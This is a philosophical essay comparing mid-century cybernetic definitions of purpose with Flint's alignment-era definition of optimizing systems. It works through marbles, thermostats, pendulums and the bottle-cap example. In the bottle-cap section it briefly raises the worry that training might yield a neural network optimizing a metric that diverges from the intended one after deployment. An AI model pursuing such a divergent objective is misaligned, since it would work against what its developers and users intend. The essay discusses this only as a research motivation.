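# Do the Classic Objections to Cybernetic Accounts of Purpose Apply to Modern Definitions of Optimization?

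## What the old and the new definitions say

A cybernetic account of purpose defines goal-directed behaviour by what a system observably does. The system heads for some end, reaches it from various starting points, and makes corrections when something interferes. The definition does not depend on whether the system has a mind or a designer with intentions. Philosophers and engineers developed accounts of this kind between the 1940s and the 1970s. Biologists had long described a falcon's behaviour as directed at prey, and the new heat-seeking missiles, speed governors and thermostats made it natural to describe machines the same way. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) describes the programme as reductionist because it sought to explain the pattern of behaviour that falcon and missile share in purely causal terms, which would make talk of goals a convenient shorthand for mechanism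 of a certain complexity.

Critics replied with counterexamples. A similar definition later appeared in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an "optimizing system" as, roughly, a physical system that moves from a large set of states into a much smaller one, and continues to do so when disturbed. Flint was defining optimization and did not claim to analyse purpose, but the two definitions are similar enough that we should expect the old counterexamples to cause problems for his too. How serious those problems are depends on the exact wording of both definitions.

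### Purpose as a kind of behaviour

The cybernetic literature on purpose starts with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). In it, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow take an object "relatively abstracted from its surroundings" and consider only its output (the changes it produces around it) and its input (the outside events that modify it), ignoring what is inside. They then classify behaviour by repeated division. Behaviour is active when the object itself supplies the energy, so a thrown stone's behaviour is not active. Active behaviour is purposeful when it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or in space, with another object or event.

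Under the cybernetic definition, a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful. A clock is not, even though it was designed for a purpose, because its movement does not tend toward a specific final condition. A gun is not purposeful either, because its owner can also fire it at random.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" concedes that its definition, which relies on the words "may be interpreted", is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but keeps it on the ground that the concept is useful. Its main support for the definition is that a person who voluntarily lifts a glass of water selects the purpose and leaves the movements to the muscles, so the purpose is a physiological fact rather than a matter of arbitrary interpretation. That may well be right about people, but it gives an observer no rule for deciding what goal a torpedo has, or whether another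 machine has a goal at all.

Feedback was supposed to make the definition precise. An object has negative feedback, in the relevant sense, when the margin of error between its present state and the goal controls its behaviour. "Signals from the goal" hold back outputs that would otherwise overshoot. For instance, a machine homing on a moving light steers by the light's direction and intensity. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour of this type. Their definition still depends on interpretation, however, because they measure the error against the final state "interpreted as the purpose".

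They also waver on whether purpose needs feedback. They write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it, since some signals from the goal must arrive at some time, but a few lines later they describe purposeful behaviour that lacks it. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that no signal from the frog could alter the movement once it has begun. The two remarks are consistent only if a signal before the strike counts as feedback, in which case "feedback" means little more than taking aim. Feedback also does not guarantee success. If the light-seeking machine overshoots by more each time it corrects itself, its swings grow until it misses the light altogether. They compare this to a patient with cerebellar disease, whose hand shakes more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth.

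The light, the frog and the torpedo's target are *goal-objects*, the things the behaviour is directed at. On the 1943 account, a goal-object must exist, because something has to give off the signals.

Later writers defined purpose by the pattern of behaviour, without requiring signals. In 1945 the biologist E. S. Russell described "the use of alternative means towards the same end" as a mark of directed activity. Two philosophers of science, Richard Braithwaite in 1953 and Ernest Nagel in 1961, turned this idea into formal conditions. Braithwaite's central concept was *plasticity*, the capacity to reach the same end by different paths or from different starting points. A falcon released anywhere in a field will make its way to prey nearby, so its behaviour is plastic with respect to catching prey.

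Nagel combined plasticity with *persistence*, the capacity to adjust so as to reach the end when something interferes. In Tugby's account, a persistent system makes compensatory changes that keep it on course for the outcome within some range of disturbances. A disturbance is something that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated. The human body is persistent with respect to a temperature of 37°C because it compensates for a sudden cold spell that would otherwise lower its temperature. Nagel also required that the variables involved in the compensation be able to vary independently of one another, a condition he needed to exclude marbles and pendulums.

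Gerd Sommerhoff's proposal of 1950, *directive correlation*, is the most exact of the older definitions. He looked for the mark of purpose in a match between what a system does and what it has to cope with. Call the outcome G, the response R and the circumstance E. Response and circumstance both depend on some earlier variable C, so write them R(C) and E(C). In simplified form, the response is directively correlated with the circumstance, with respect to G, if there is a range of values of C such that for any two values c and c′ in the range:

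R(c) together with E(c′) brings about G if and only if c = c′.

Only matched pairs of response and circumstance produce the outcome. Both must therefore vary as C varies, because if the response were the same at two values of C, it would also succeed in a mismatched pair.

For a gun that tracks an aircraft, C is the aircraft's speed when the gun's instruments take their reading. If a shell needs five seconds to reach the aircraft's height, an aircraft flying at 180, 200 or 220 metres per second will have moved 900, 1,000 or 1,100 metres by then. That displacement is E, and the response R is the gun's lead, or how far ahead of the aircraft it points. If the shell must burst within 20 metres of the aircraft to do damage, only three of the nine combinations of lead and displacement give a hit, and the tracking gun produces the right one at each speed. A gun bolted in place with a lead of 1,000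 metres hits when the speed happens to be 200 metres per second. That hit involves no directive correlation, because the gun's aim would have been the same at any other speed. Whether a single hit involves directive correlation therefore depends on where the gun would have pointed at other speeds, so Sommerhoff could distinguish aiming from luck without mentioning signals from the target during the shell's flight.

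### Optimization as convergence

Flint contrasted his definition with an earlier one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In 2008, Yudkowsky treated optimization as producing an outcome that ranks high in an agent's preferences and would be very unlikely to arise by itself. He measured it in *bits of optimization*, the base-2 logarithm of the size of the reference set of states divided by the size of the set reached. An outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 therefore represents 10 bits.

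Yudkowsky's measure requires an agent with preferences, and Flint wanted a definition that doesn't. He considers a whole physical system, containing both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it works on, and doesn't assume that the two can always be separated. The system's *configuration space* is the set of all states that a chosen description allows it to be in. This space contains a *target set* (Flint's "target configuration set") and a larger set that includes it, the *basin of attraction*. The system is an *optimizing system* if it tends to evolve into the target set from any starting point in the basin, and if it keeps this tendency toward the same target set despite *perturbations*, which are changes made to it from outside while it is running.

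Flint's first example is a computer program that finds the square root of two by looking for the number x that minimizes (x² − 2)². It starts with a guess, calculates the slope of the function there, moves the guess a little way downhill, and repeats. The slope is 4x(x² − 2), so with a starting guess of 1 and a step size of 0.05, for example, the guesses run 1, 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410, 1.413, approaching 1.41421. If someone uses a debugger to change the guess to 2 mid-run, the slope there is 16, so the next step subtracts 0.8 and brings the guess to 1.2, from which it converges as before. Flint points out that most programs would crash or return a wrong answer after such a change.

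Here the configuration space is the set of values that the guess can take, the target set is the square root of two, and overwriting the guess is the perturbation. Flint gives the basin as every number the variable can represent, which is too broad. If the guess is overwritten with 0, the slope is 0 and the program never moves again. From −1, the program settles on minus the square root of two, which minimises the function just as well. From 4, at the same step size, the next two guesses are −7.2 and about 64.6, each overshoot larger than the last. Rosenblueth and colleagues described this runaway oscillation in a machine with undamped feedback, and it also occurs here, in the new definition's main example. This does not refute the definition, since Flint holds that every basin has an edge, and the program does converge from anywhere above 0 and up to 2. But one has to work out each basin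 from the dynamics.

The same clauses apply to people. Flint imagines a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials, a blueprint and a reason to work. If someone removes some of their walls at night, the builders put up new ones in the morning. But if someone scrambles the atoms in the chamber thoroughly enough, no builders are left, and the chamber no longer tends toward a finished house.

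He grades optimizing systems by *robustness*, which is how many kinds of perturbation, and how large, a system can absorb and still reach its target set. The square-root program absorbs changes to one variable but would probably fail after a change to almost any other. He also grades them by *retargetability*, the extent to which a very small change can give a system a different target set while leaving it an optimizing system. A robot that carries a vase to one spot will carry it to another after a few alterations to its memory, but giving a tree differently shaped leaves would require changing the genes in all its cells at once. The two measures can conflict. Replacing the 2 in the square-root program with a 3 makes it converge on the square root of three, which counts toward its retargetability but against its robustness.

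### The clauses side by side

| | Older accounts | Flint |
|---|---|---|
| What one examines | An object set apart from its surroundings (Rosenblueth and colleagues) | The whole system, optimizer and optimized together |
| The end | A final condition relative to another object or event; later, any specified outcome | A target set in configuration space |
| Different starting points | Plasticity | Basin of attraction |
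| Interference | Persistence: the system compensates for what would otherwise prevent the outcome | The tendency toward the target set continues despite perturbations |
| Mechanism | Negative feedback (1943); matched response and circumstance (Sommerhoff) | None required |
| Size of the end | No condition | Target set smaller than the basin |
| The interpreter | Behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal | No mention, though somebody chooses the configuration space |

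Plasticity and the basin of attraction are nearly equivalent. The rows on interference differ more than they appear to. Persistence requires the system to make a change without which it would have failed, while Flint requires only that it still reach the target. The square-root program meets both conditions, because without its further steps the overwritten guess would stay at 2. But many things reach their target regardless of what one does to them and never compensate for anything.

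Flint's perturbation clause adds a requirement when a perturbation changes something the description left out, for example by putting an obstacle in the way, because the system's earlier tendency to reach the target set then guarantees nothing. One reader who reviewed the essay called the clause redundant, and this is correct for pushes from one state in the basin to another, since every state in the basin leads to the target set. Flint clearly cared about the clause. When another reader suggested replacing the target set with a ranking of states, he answered that the definition ought to point to systems that "get back on track" when pushed. How much the clause requires of a system depends on which variables the configuration space includes.

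Flint relates his essay to Yudkowsky's work, to other work on AI and agency, and to the mathematics of dynamical systems, where his target set is called an attractor. A commenter on the essay brought up the cybernetic tradition, writing that the essay recalled work of the 1950s in which people inspired by Wiener had tried to define purposeful behaviour as "robust convergence to a goal state". The description fits, although the effort began in 1943 and Wiener was one of the authors. The commenter then discussed existential catastrophe, which Flint had described as life on Earth leaving its basin of attraction, but did not mention the critics' objections to the earlier definitions.

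### Four objections and a test

The critics' objections come down to four.

- *The equilibrium problem*, as the philosopher Mark Bedau named it, is the difficulty of keeping pendulums, marbles in bowls and the like out of the class of goal-directed systems, when they too reach one end from many starting points.
- The goal may not exist, or the system may never reach it, and then there are no signals from the goal and no outcome on which to base the ascription.
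- Several goals may fit the same behaviour equally well, a complaint that Israel Scheffler pressed against Braithwaite as Richard Taylor had pressed similar ones against the 1943 paper.
- The observer decides what belongs to the system, which variables describe it and what counts as its end, so the purpose may lie in the description and nowhere else.

Whether a classic objection carries over to a modern definition depends on two questions. The first is whether the old counterexample satisfies the new definition once we specify the counterexample's configuration space, basin, target set and perturbations. If it does, the second is whether we can write the old repair as a clause of the new definition, using only states, sets of states, the system's dynamics and outside changes to the system. A repair that refers to what the system wants or what its designer meant fails, because both families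 of definition are meant to avoid relying on wants or intentions.

A counterexample that satisfies the new clauses does not necessarily count equally against the old and new definitions. The older writers were trying to capture what biologists and engineers mean when they call something goal-directed, so a case that nobody would call goal-directed counted directly against their definitions. Flint wanted to mark out a class of systems that deserve study because of "their potential to reshape the world". He can accept some odd members, but not so many that membership gives no information about that potential.

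The clock that Rosenblueth and colleagues ruled out is a fair test of the method. For a fully wound pendulum clock, the configuration space is the pendulum's position and speed. The escapement, a toothed mechanism that gives the pendulum a small push as it swings, brings it to one steady width of swing. If the swing is a little too wide, friction removes more energy than the escapement adds and the swing narrows, while the reverse happens if it is a little too narrow. The steady swing is a target set, the range of swings that settle into it is a basin, and the clock recovers from perturbation.

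The clock's pendulum never comes to rest, but this doesn't exclude it from Flint's definition, because he counts a stable loop through a sequence of states as a target set. His example, a satellite in orbit, is a poor one, since he notes elsewhere in the essay that a satellite knocked off its orbit has no tendency to return. The clock meets his definition and is a better example.

The 1943 repair was to require a specific final condition. In Flint's terms, the target set would have to consist of states in which the system stops changing. This excludes an ordinary thermostat, which switches the heating on and off so that the room's temperature cycles between two limits, even though the thermostat is a stock example of what the cybernetic writers wanted to include. If the clause is relaxed to require only that some quantity end up within a narrow band and stay there, the room's temperature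 qualifies. But so does the width of the clock pendulum's swing, so the relaxed clause no longer excludes the clock.

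## A marble in a bowl: systems that only come to rest

A clock needs a weight and an escapement to keep its swing steady, but far simpler things also return to one state after a disturbance, and they gave the cybernetic writers more trouble. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl rolls back and forth until it settles at the lowest point, and it returns there if someone flicks it up the side. A damped pendulum, which gradually loses energy to the air, behaves similarly. After a gust of wind, its swings shrink until the bob hangs still. Hardly anyone would call the marble or the pendulum goal-directed.

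Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), shows why the older definitions include systems like the marble anyway. He restates plasticity and persistence in terms of deflecting forces, which push a system away from its end state, and restoring forces, which push it back. A system is plastic if its restoring forces can vary in strength and direction. It is persistent if, within limits, they eventually balance the deflecting forces. The marble's restoring force is gravity acting along the slope of the bowl. This force is zero at the bottom and points toward the bottom from everywhere else, and in a round bowl it grows as the marble climbs. So the marble is both plastic and persistent.

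Tugby's definition of persistence requires only that a system make changes that keep it on course. The marble meets this requirement, because the force on it changes when someone displaces it, and without that change it would not come back. One could object that the marble just rolls, while a thermostat compensates by switching on a heater. Anyone who makes this objection has to explain which changes count as compensation without mentioning goals.

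Responses to obstacles are a better place to look for a difference. Tugby's book *Teleology* (2024) describes a persistent system as one that takes another route to its goal when something blocks its path. A falcon would fly over a hedge, but a ridge of clay across the bowl stops the marble for good. Yet the marble will roll around a peg, and a thermostat whose only heater has burnt out has no other way to warm the room. The ability to get around obstacles is a matter of degree. According to *Teleology*, Braithwaite and Nagel both held that plasticity and persistence come in degrees, as did Rosenblueth and Wiener in 1950.

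Nagel could therefore have called the marble slightly goal-directed, but he declined. In a passage Bedau quotes, he argues that if such systems counted, the term would apply to nearly all processes, and the concept "would not be differentiating, and would therefore be superfluous". Ripples on a pond die away, a plucked string falls silent, and a cup of coffee cools to room temperature, each from many starting points and after many kinds of interference. If all of these are goal-directed, we learn nothing about a woodpecker when we call its search for grubs goal-directed.

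Bedau adds that, on the behavioural test, a defective system would have the wrong goal. Suppose a thermostat's switch jams and the heater runs constantly. The room warms until it loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it, perhaps at 31°C, and it returns to 31°C after someone airs it. On the test, 31°C is the goal, though everyone would say that the thermostat is failing to keep the room at 20°C. He also doesn't think it helps to count a persistent system as goal-directed only when people take an interest in its end state. No system would then have been goal-directed before people existed, and a person can care a great deal whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl without giving the marble a goal.

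### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel's remedy was to require that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent, or "orthogonal", meaning that within certain limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. Bedau traces this condition to Sommerhoff, and the anti-aircraft gun shows why Sommerhoff would need it. A gun can physically point 900 metres ahead of an aircraft that will travel 1,100, so a match between the gun's lead and the aircraft's speed is informative. But a marble three centimetres up the left side of a bowl cannot be subject to the force that acts on a marble one centimetre up the right side. Because mismatched combinations of position and force are impossible, the marble cannot be credited with matching them.

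Nagel left it unclear which variables have to be independent. Bedau finds fault with each of the possible readings, which he numbers S1 to S6. His standard example of a real goal-directed system is a simplified account of the water in a mammal's blood. The blood stays near 90 per cent water because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it into the blood at rates that change with the concentration.

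S1 requires at least two independent variables of any kind. It excludes an idealised marble or pendulum because gravity alone governs them. But if the bob hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with air temperature, then temperature is a second variable. Or one can hang the pendulum from a balloon whose height varies with air pressure, which slightly changes the pull of gravity on the bob. Neither change gives the pendulum a goal. Even without such changes, almost any real pendulum has a bob that wears or a length that varies a little, so S1 excludes only ideal systems, which are rare.

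S2 requires two independent *restoring* forces. The rubber-band and balloon pendulums have only gravity to bring them back, whereas the blood has both kidneys and muscles. So Bedau makes the bob out of steel and puts a magnet underneath. The result is still a pendulum, but gravity and magnetism now both return the bob to the bottom.

S3 also requires the restoring forces to be coordinated, which gravity and the magnet are not. But the kidneys and the muscles are not coordinated either, since each responds directly only to the concentration of water in the blood. S3 therefore excludes the system the definition most needs to include. Bedau says S3 also admits some complicated equilibrium systems.

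S4 instead requires the deflecting forces to be independent of the restoring forces. This fits what Nagel said about pendulums, where the displacement caused by the wind also determines the restoring force. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield criticised the condition in a 1976 book. The trouble is that a persistent system is one whose restoring forces match whatever deflects it. For example, the more water a mammal drinks, the faster its kidneys remove it. If the two kinds of force had to be independent, hardly any goal-directed system would qualify.

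In his 1977 lectures, Nagel answered Woodfield with S5, which requires the deflecting and restoring variables to be independent *apart from* the balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms, which spread as the engine speeds up and close the steam valve through a linkage. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, because no known law of nature ties the two together. They are linked only because somebody built the connection. In a pendulum, Nagel thought, the laws of nature themselves link the deflecting and restoring variables.

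Bedau replies that a bowl is constructed too. He argues that if someone shatters it or slices off its sides, nothing balances the forces that deflect the marble, so the marble satisfies S5 as well as the governor does. This isn't quite convincing, because a disconnected governor still has arms that can spread, whereas a shattered bowl exerts no restoring force at all, and one may doubt that a missing force varies independently of anything. His own magnetic pendulum is a better example because it behaves as Nagel said the governor does. If someone unscrews the magnet and moves it by hand, any pull on the bob can occur with any push from the wind. Once the magnet is back in its mount, its pull depends on how far the wind has moved the bob.

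S5 also makes the verdict depend on what physicists know. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, reports that Nagel required variables that *known* laws of nature do not determinately connect, and accepted that the result was relative to the state of science. Nagel had already noted in 1961 that physicists who held the pre-Newtonian doctrine that bodies have natural places regarded the descent of heavy bodies and the ascent of smoke as goal-directed. On that doctrine, a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl would have counted too. Nagel seems not to have minded, but this dependence on current knowledge fits badly with the idea that goal-directedness lies in a system's own organisation.

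The last proposal, S6, from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, requires that the causal connection between deflecting and restoring variables not be simple and direct. Bedau responds with an absurd pendulum. A steel bob hangs on a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet, and the whole apparatus hangs from the bob of another pendulum. He puts it in a gravity-free chamber, powers the magnet from a distant waterfall, and makes the temperature in the chamber depend on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal connections are no longer simple and direct, but the bob still has no goal.

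That defeats the claim that complexity is enough. It doesn't rule out every arrangement of parts, because none of these additions corrects an error. The traffic on the bridge changes the length of the rubber band whether or not the bob is off centre. Suppose one added a sensor for the bob's position, and then a circuit that strengthened the magnet whenever the sensor registered a displacement. A few more steps would produce the kind of controller that the cybernetic writers wanted to include, and with each step it would get harder to defend the judgement that the new part makes no difference. Bedau expects every condition of this type to fail, since he thinks that what the marble lacks is any value in its behaviour, and he refers to a general argument he gives elsewhere. The six failures alone don't establish that. *Teleology* observes that such counterexamples rely on intuitions about what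 falls under a concept, and that it is difficult to say whether firm conclusions follow from them.

### Flint's scale

Flint does not need S1 to S6, because he accepts the marble as an optimizing system. One of his examples is a ball in a valley, where the target set is the low points. The ball reaches one of them from any starting point in the valley, even if someone changes its position or velocity on the way, so it is an optimizing system. The thermostat with the jammed switch is not a problem for his definition either. Its room is an optimizing system whose target is 31°C, and his definition does not imply that anyone wanted that temperature.

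His perturbation clause does exclude some systems. A satellite stays in its new orbit after a nudge, and a frictionless pendulum swings at a new width forever after a push, so neither returns to its earlier state. Bedau lists the pendulum among the equilibrium systems, with constant swinging as its equilibrium state, and holds that equilibrium systems are plastic and persistent. It is hard to see how the pendulum could be. It doesn't return to a swing of one particular width after a push, and if any width counts as equilibrium, it was in that state from the start and merely stays there, like water in a capped bottle.

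This is a small advantage of Flint's wording, similar to that of S1, because it excludes systems without friction, and nearly everything has friction. Even Flint's other example of a non-optimizing system, billiard balls bouncing around a table, has friction and fits the definition. Flint reasons that if someone moves one of the balls, they come to rest in a different arrangement, so there is no set of configurations toward which they evolve despite perturbations. But the set of all arrangements in which every ball is still is such a set. If a configuration includes velocities, as it must if changing the ball's velocity is one of the perturbations in the valley, then that set is a tiny part of all the configurations. The balls reach it from any start and after any nudge, so the table optimizes for stillness in the same sense that the valley optimizes for the ball being low.

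So Nagel's worry applies to the new definition in full. Most things that lose energy will be optimizing systems for some target set. Flint responds by grading these systems by strength. He adds to the valley a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If a barrier blocks the ball, a sufficiently capable robot lifts the ball over it. If someone turns the ball into a cube so that it can't roll, the robot can presumably carry it. Flint calls the ball alone a weak case of optimization and the ball with the robot a stronger one, and describes the difference as "a continuous gradient of increasing robustness to perturbations".

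This concedes Nagel's point that "optimizing system" by itself conveys very little, but the concept may still be useful. Every physical object has a mass, and mass is still worth measuring because objects have different amounts of it and the amounts affect what happens. Nagel's complaint was about a yes-or-no term. His own account already had degrees, since a system was more or less directively organised according to the range of variations it could compensate for. *Teleology* suggests accepting that the ball in a bowl is goal-directed to a lesser degree than a homing missile. Whether that reply works depends on whether the scale orders things in an informative way.

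The ball with the robot fairly clearly ranks above the ball alone. The valley still slopes, so the ball rolls back after every shove it would have recovered from before, and the robot also deals with barriers. The only complication is that the robot itself is fragile. Flint notes that changing a single bit of memory might disable the robot, or might reverse a sign in its code so that it works to put the ball at the highest point. If the robot is disabled, the ball still rolls down as before, but a robot with a reversed sign is worse than no robot.

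Comparisons between unrelated systems are much less clear. A marble at the bottom of a bowl returns there after shoves, changes of temperature and years of neglect. A thermostat copes with open windows and crowds of visitors, but not with a power cut. To decide which is more robust, we would have to choose how much weight to give each disturbance, and Flint's definition of robustness includes no such weights. The older scale of persistence has the same problem. Suppes reports Nagel's point that the knee-jerk reflex lacks persistence, so a marble would rank above a reflex that involves a spinal cord. We can use Flint's scale to show that adding a part has made a given system more robust to a given list of disturbances, but I doubt we can use it to put marbles, thermostats and trees in a single ranking.

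### One equation for a marble and a thermostat

The comparison between marble and thermostat gets sharper if we write down how each of them moves. Put the marble in a bowl of thick oil, so that it creeps down without overshooting, and let x be its position and x* the lowest point. Let the thermostat be a proportional one, which heats or cools the room at a rate proportional to the gap between the temperature x and the setting x*. Both then obey

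x′ = −k(x − x*) + d,

where x′ is the rate at which x changes, k measures how strongly the slope or the heat pump pushes back, and d is a steady disturbance. For the marble, d might be a current in the oil, and for the room, sunshine through a window.

If k = 0.5 and d = 0.1, then without the restoring term x would drift by 0.1 per unit of time indefinitely. With it, x settles 0.2 away from x*, where 0.5 × (x − x*) = 0.1. The marble rests 0.2 centimetres from the lowest point, and the room stays 0.2 degrees too warm. When the disturbance stops, both return to x*.

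No choice of target set separates the marble from the proportional thermostat. Under a steady disturbance, neither stays exactly at x*, but both stay within a quarter of a unit of it. They can also have similar limits. If the rim of the bowl is one centimetre from the centre, a current stronger than 0.5 carries the marble out, and a heat pump with a maximum output of 0.5 can't offset sunshine stronger than 0.5. The Watt governor has the same defect as the proportional thermostat, since an engine under a heavier load settles at a slightly lower speed.

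Engineers remove the remaining error by adding an integral term, which responds to the error accumulated over time. Call the accumulated error z. It grows at the rate z′ = x − x*, and the controller pushes back against it as well:

x′ = −k(x − x*) − mz + d.

The system can come to rest only when z stops changing, which happens only when x = x*. With m = 0.05, z settles at 2, and the integral term supplies 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, which exactly cancels the disturbance. If the system starts at x = x* and z = 0 when the sun comes out, the errors are as follows.

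| Time | Error of the marble and the proportional thermostat | Error with the integral term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.126 | 0.122 |
| 5 | 0.184 | 0.151 |
| 10 | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 0.200 | 0.028 |
| 40 | 0.200 | 0.002 |

An observer could measure this difference in behaviour, and it doesn't depend on anyone's wants. But it would be the wrong place to draw the line between things that merely come to rest and things that pursue an end, because it groups the proportional thermostat and the governor with the marble.

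It doesn't even exclude pendulums. Consider a damped pendulum in a steady wind. Let x be the *velocity* of the bob, x* be zero, and z be the bob's displacement from its lowest point. For small swings, air resistance slows the bob in proportion to its velocity, gravity pulls it back in proportion to its displacement, and the wind adds a constant push. Displacement is accumulated velocity, just as z in the integral controller is accumulated error. The pendulum therefore obeys the same two equations as the integral controller, and it counts as one if being still is the target set. The bob comes to rest where gravity cancels the wind, so its final velocity is exactly zero whatever the strength of the wind, within limits.

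The equations leave out where the energy comes from. The 1943 paper required the object to supply it. The heat pump draws on a supply, while the marble uses only the energy from the flick. But an electromagnet under a steel bob also draws on a supply. The equations also leave out what fixes x*, which matters more.

### Nagel's condition in Flint's terms

Flint could borrow the independence condition. His definition doesn't assume that one can tell the engine of optimization from its object, and he argues that a tree has no separate engine. The original condition doesn't need that distinction either. It requires that any value of one variable be compatible with any value of the others, which means that the configuration space must contain every combination of their values. This is a requirement on states alone, so it can be expressed in the new vocabulary.

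The requirement of two independent variables doesn't exclude the right things, because whether a system meets it depends on how fully one describes the system. The equation x′ = −k(x − x*) + d describes both the marble and the thermostat with a single variable, so the requirement excludes both. A fuller description of the thermostat meets the requirement. A real heat pump takes time to respond, so for a while it may go on heating a room that is already too warm, and its output is then a second variable that can take any value at any temperature. But a fuller description of the marble can meet the requirement too, since a marble in air instead of oil can have any velocity at any position.

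S2 and S3 are harder to translate because they require a count of the restoring forces, and Flint's account provides only the dynamics of the whole system. One could split the dynamics into contributions from different parts, such as the kidneys and the muscles, but this needs a principled way of dividing a system into parts. It is not obvious what the count would be for a tree.

S5 fares worst. Nagel's idea was that dismantling the system destroys the balance between disturbance and correction. In Flint's terms, there must be some change that would stop the system from evolving toward the target set. But Flint holds that every basin of attraction has an edge, so every optimizing system already meets this condition, and adding it would change nothing. One could make it stricter by requiring that the change leave two working pieces, as disconnecting a governor leaves an engine and a pair of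 arms. The square-root program would qualify, because stopping the loop leaves the guess in memory. So would the magnetic pendulum, which can be separated into a magnet and a bob. The tree might not, since sawing it up does not leave an engine and a separate object. The stricter condition would therefore not help Flint, who regards the tree as a definite case of an optimizing system.

### What fixes the target

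The marble and the proportional thermostat obey the same equation, but x* is set differently in each. For the marble, x* is the lowest point of the bowl, so changing it requires moving or reshaping the bowl. For the thermostat, x* is the position of a dial or a few bits in a memory chip. A small turn of the dial from 20°C to 23°C changes the temperature at which the whole room settles, and the system corrects disturbances around the new temperature exactly as before.

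This is Flint's retargetability. He says a microscopic change generally won't make a ball in a valley roll to a different place, and he places a tree between the ball and systems that such a change can redirect. But the number of cells one would have to edit to change the shape of a tree's leaves depends on its age. Flint's basin of attraction for the tree includes a seed in the ground, whose embryo has far fewer cells to edit, and a change to the single fertilised cell from which the embryo grew would have reached all of them. A tree becomes less retargetable as it grows, while its tendency to reach full size stays much the same.

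Retargetability is a better dividing line than anything in Nagel's sequence. We can define it in terms of states and outside changes, given some measure of how small a change is. It excludes the plain marble and the plain pendulum, whose targets move only if someone rebuilds something large. It includes the thermostat, the governor with an adjustable linkage and the robot with the vase. Complexity alone doesn't make a system retargetable, so Bedau's absurd pendulum is also excluded, unless someone adds a control that moves the bob's resting place.

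A magnetic pendulum can be made retargetable. Suppose we replace its magnet with two strong electromagnets, one on the left and one on the right, and add a small switch that sends current to one or the other. The bob comes to rest near the live magnet wherever we release it, and returns there after a gust of wind. If we flip the switch, it does the same on the other side. Following Bedau's method, we would say that adding a switch to a pendulum cannot give it a goal, so retargetability fails as a criterion for having goals, like the other criteria.

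The reply to him is stronger this time. Almost the only difference between the switchable pendulum and a proportional thermostat is that the pendulum has two settings instead of many. Close to the live magnet, with enough damping, it obeys the same equation as the thermostat. Anyone who calls the thermostat goal-directed but not the pendulum needs a reason unrelated to their behaviour. Defenders of the behavioural approach can call the pendulum goal-directed with less embarrassment than the marble, since most people are more willing to say that a device with a setting aims at something.

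The result is also acceptable for Flint's purposes. He suggests that changes which move a system's target while preserving its robustness may point to a concept with "some similarity to that of an agent", and that they let people steer a system from one basin into another. A pendulum with a switch is a poor example of an agent, but a person can steer it by flipping the switch, and the marble has no such control.

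As an account of purpose, retargetability leaves out too much. It measures how easily someone could give a system a different end, but a system can have an end that is hard to change. One could build a missile with its target fixed in the shape of its hardware, so that no small change would send it after anything else. It would pursue that target around every obstacle as persistently as a programmable missile does. The grown tree is in a similar position, and so would be an animal whose instincts no small change could redirect, since its hunting would still have a purpose.

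## A bottle cap and a gas: how small the target must be

Unlike a rolling marble, a capped bottle of water on a shelf stays as it is. Flint's definition of an optimizing system excludes the bottle by requiring the target set to be smaller than the basin of attraction. This requirement also excludes some systems that clearly pursue an end, and whether it excludes a spreading gas depends on how one counts states.

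### The cap and the two measures

The bottle cap example comes from the alignment researcher Daniel Filan, who credits Abram Demski with the idea. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan worries that programmers may build optimizers without noticing. For example, a training process might select a neural network that itself searches for actions that score well on some metric, and that metric might diverge from the intended one after deployment. He wanted a definition that someone could check against source code without running the program.

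Filan argues against a family of definitions that he says includes Yudkowsky's. Under these definitions, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle's lid passes this test because it keeps in water that would otherwise evaporate or spill. But the lid, as Filan puts it, is just a rigid object that some optimizer designed.

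Suppose a bottle holds 100 molecules of water and takes up half the volume of a closed cupboard. Without a cap, each molecule would be in the bottle about half the time, so the chance of finding all 100 there would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Measured against everything the molecules could have done, keeping them all inside counts as 100 bits of optimization. If the bottle stands in a room a thousand times its volume, each molecule contributes almost 10 bits and the total is nearly 1,000, even though the bottle and cap are the same.

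Filan concedes that the cap isn't a very strong counterexample to Yudkowsky's definition, which doesn't count something as an optimizer if there is a simpler way to describe it. The cap can be described more simply as a "rigid object of a certain shape." But Filan is uncomfortable with this condition, because a system that falls short of the optimum in complicated ways, all predictable from its source code, should surely still count as an optimizer. So he adds a harder case, his own liver, where the difficulty is deciding where to draw the system's boundary.

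Comparison with absence can also miss real optimizers. Filan's later *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's cases of people who seem responsible for an act although they could not have done otherwise. Its cases are optimizers whose absence would make no difference. For example, one heater keeps a room at 20°C, and a second heater starts if the first one stops. Removing the first heater leaves the temperature unchanged, so the comparison does not count it as warming the room.

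Flint avoids the comparison by considering the bottle, cap and water together. Water that starts inside stays inside, so the target set and the basin are the same set, which gives 0 bits. He also replies that a molecule moved outside has no tendency to go back in.

Flint calls the second reply a restatement of the first, but it also answers a commenter's complaint that he had chosen the basin to get the answer he wanted. The commenter pointed out that the basin could instead be every arrangement of the molecules, inside or outside the bottle. The target would then be far smaller than the basin. But the system has to move to the target from anywhere in the basin, and water outside the bottle doesn't return, so the cap doesn't meet the definition with either basin.

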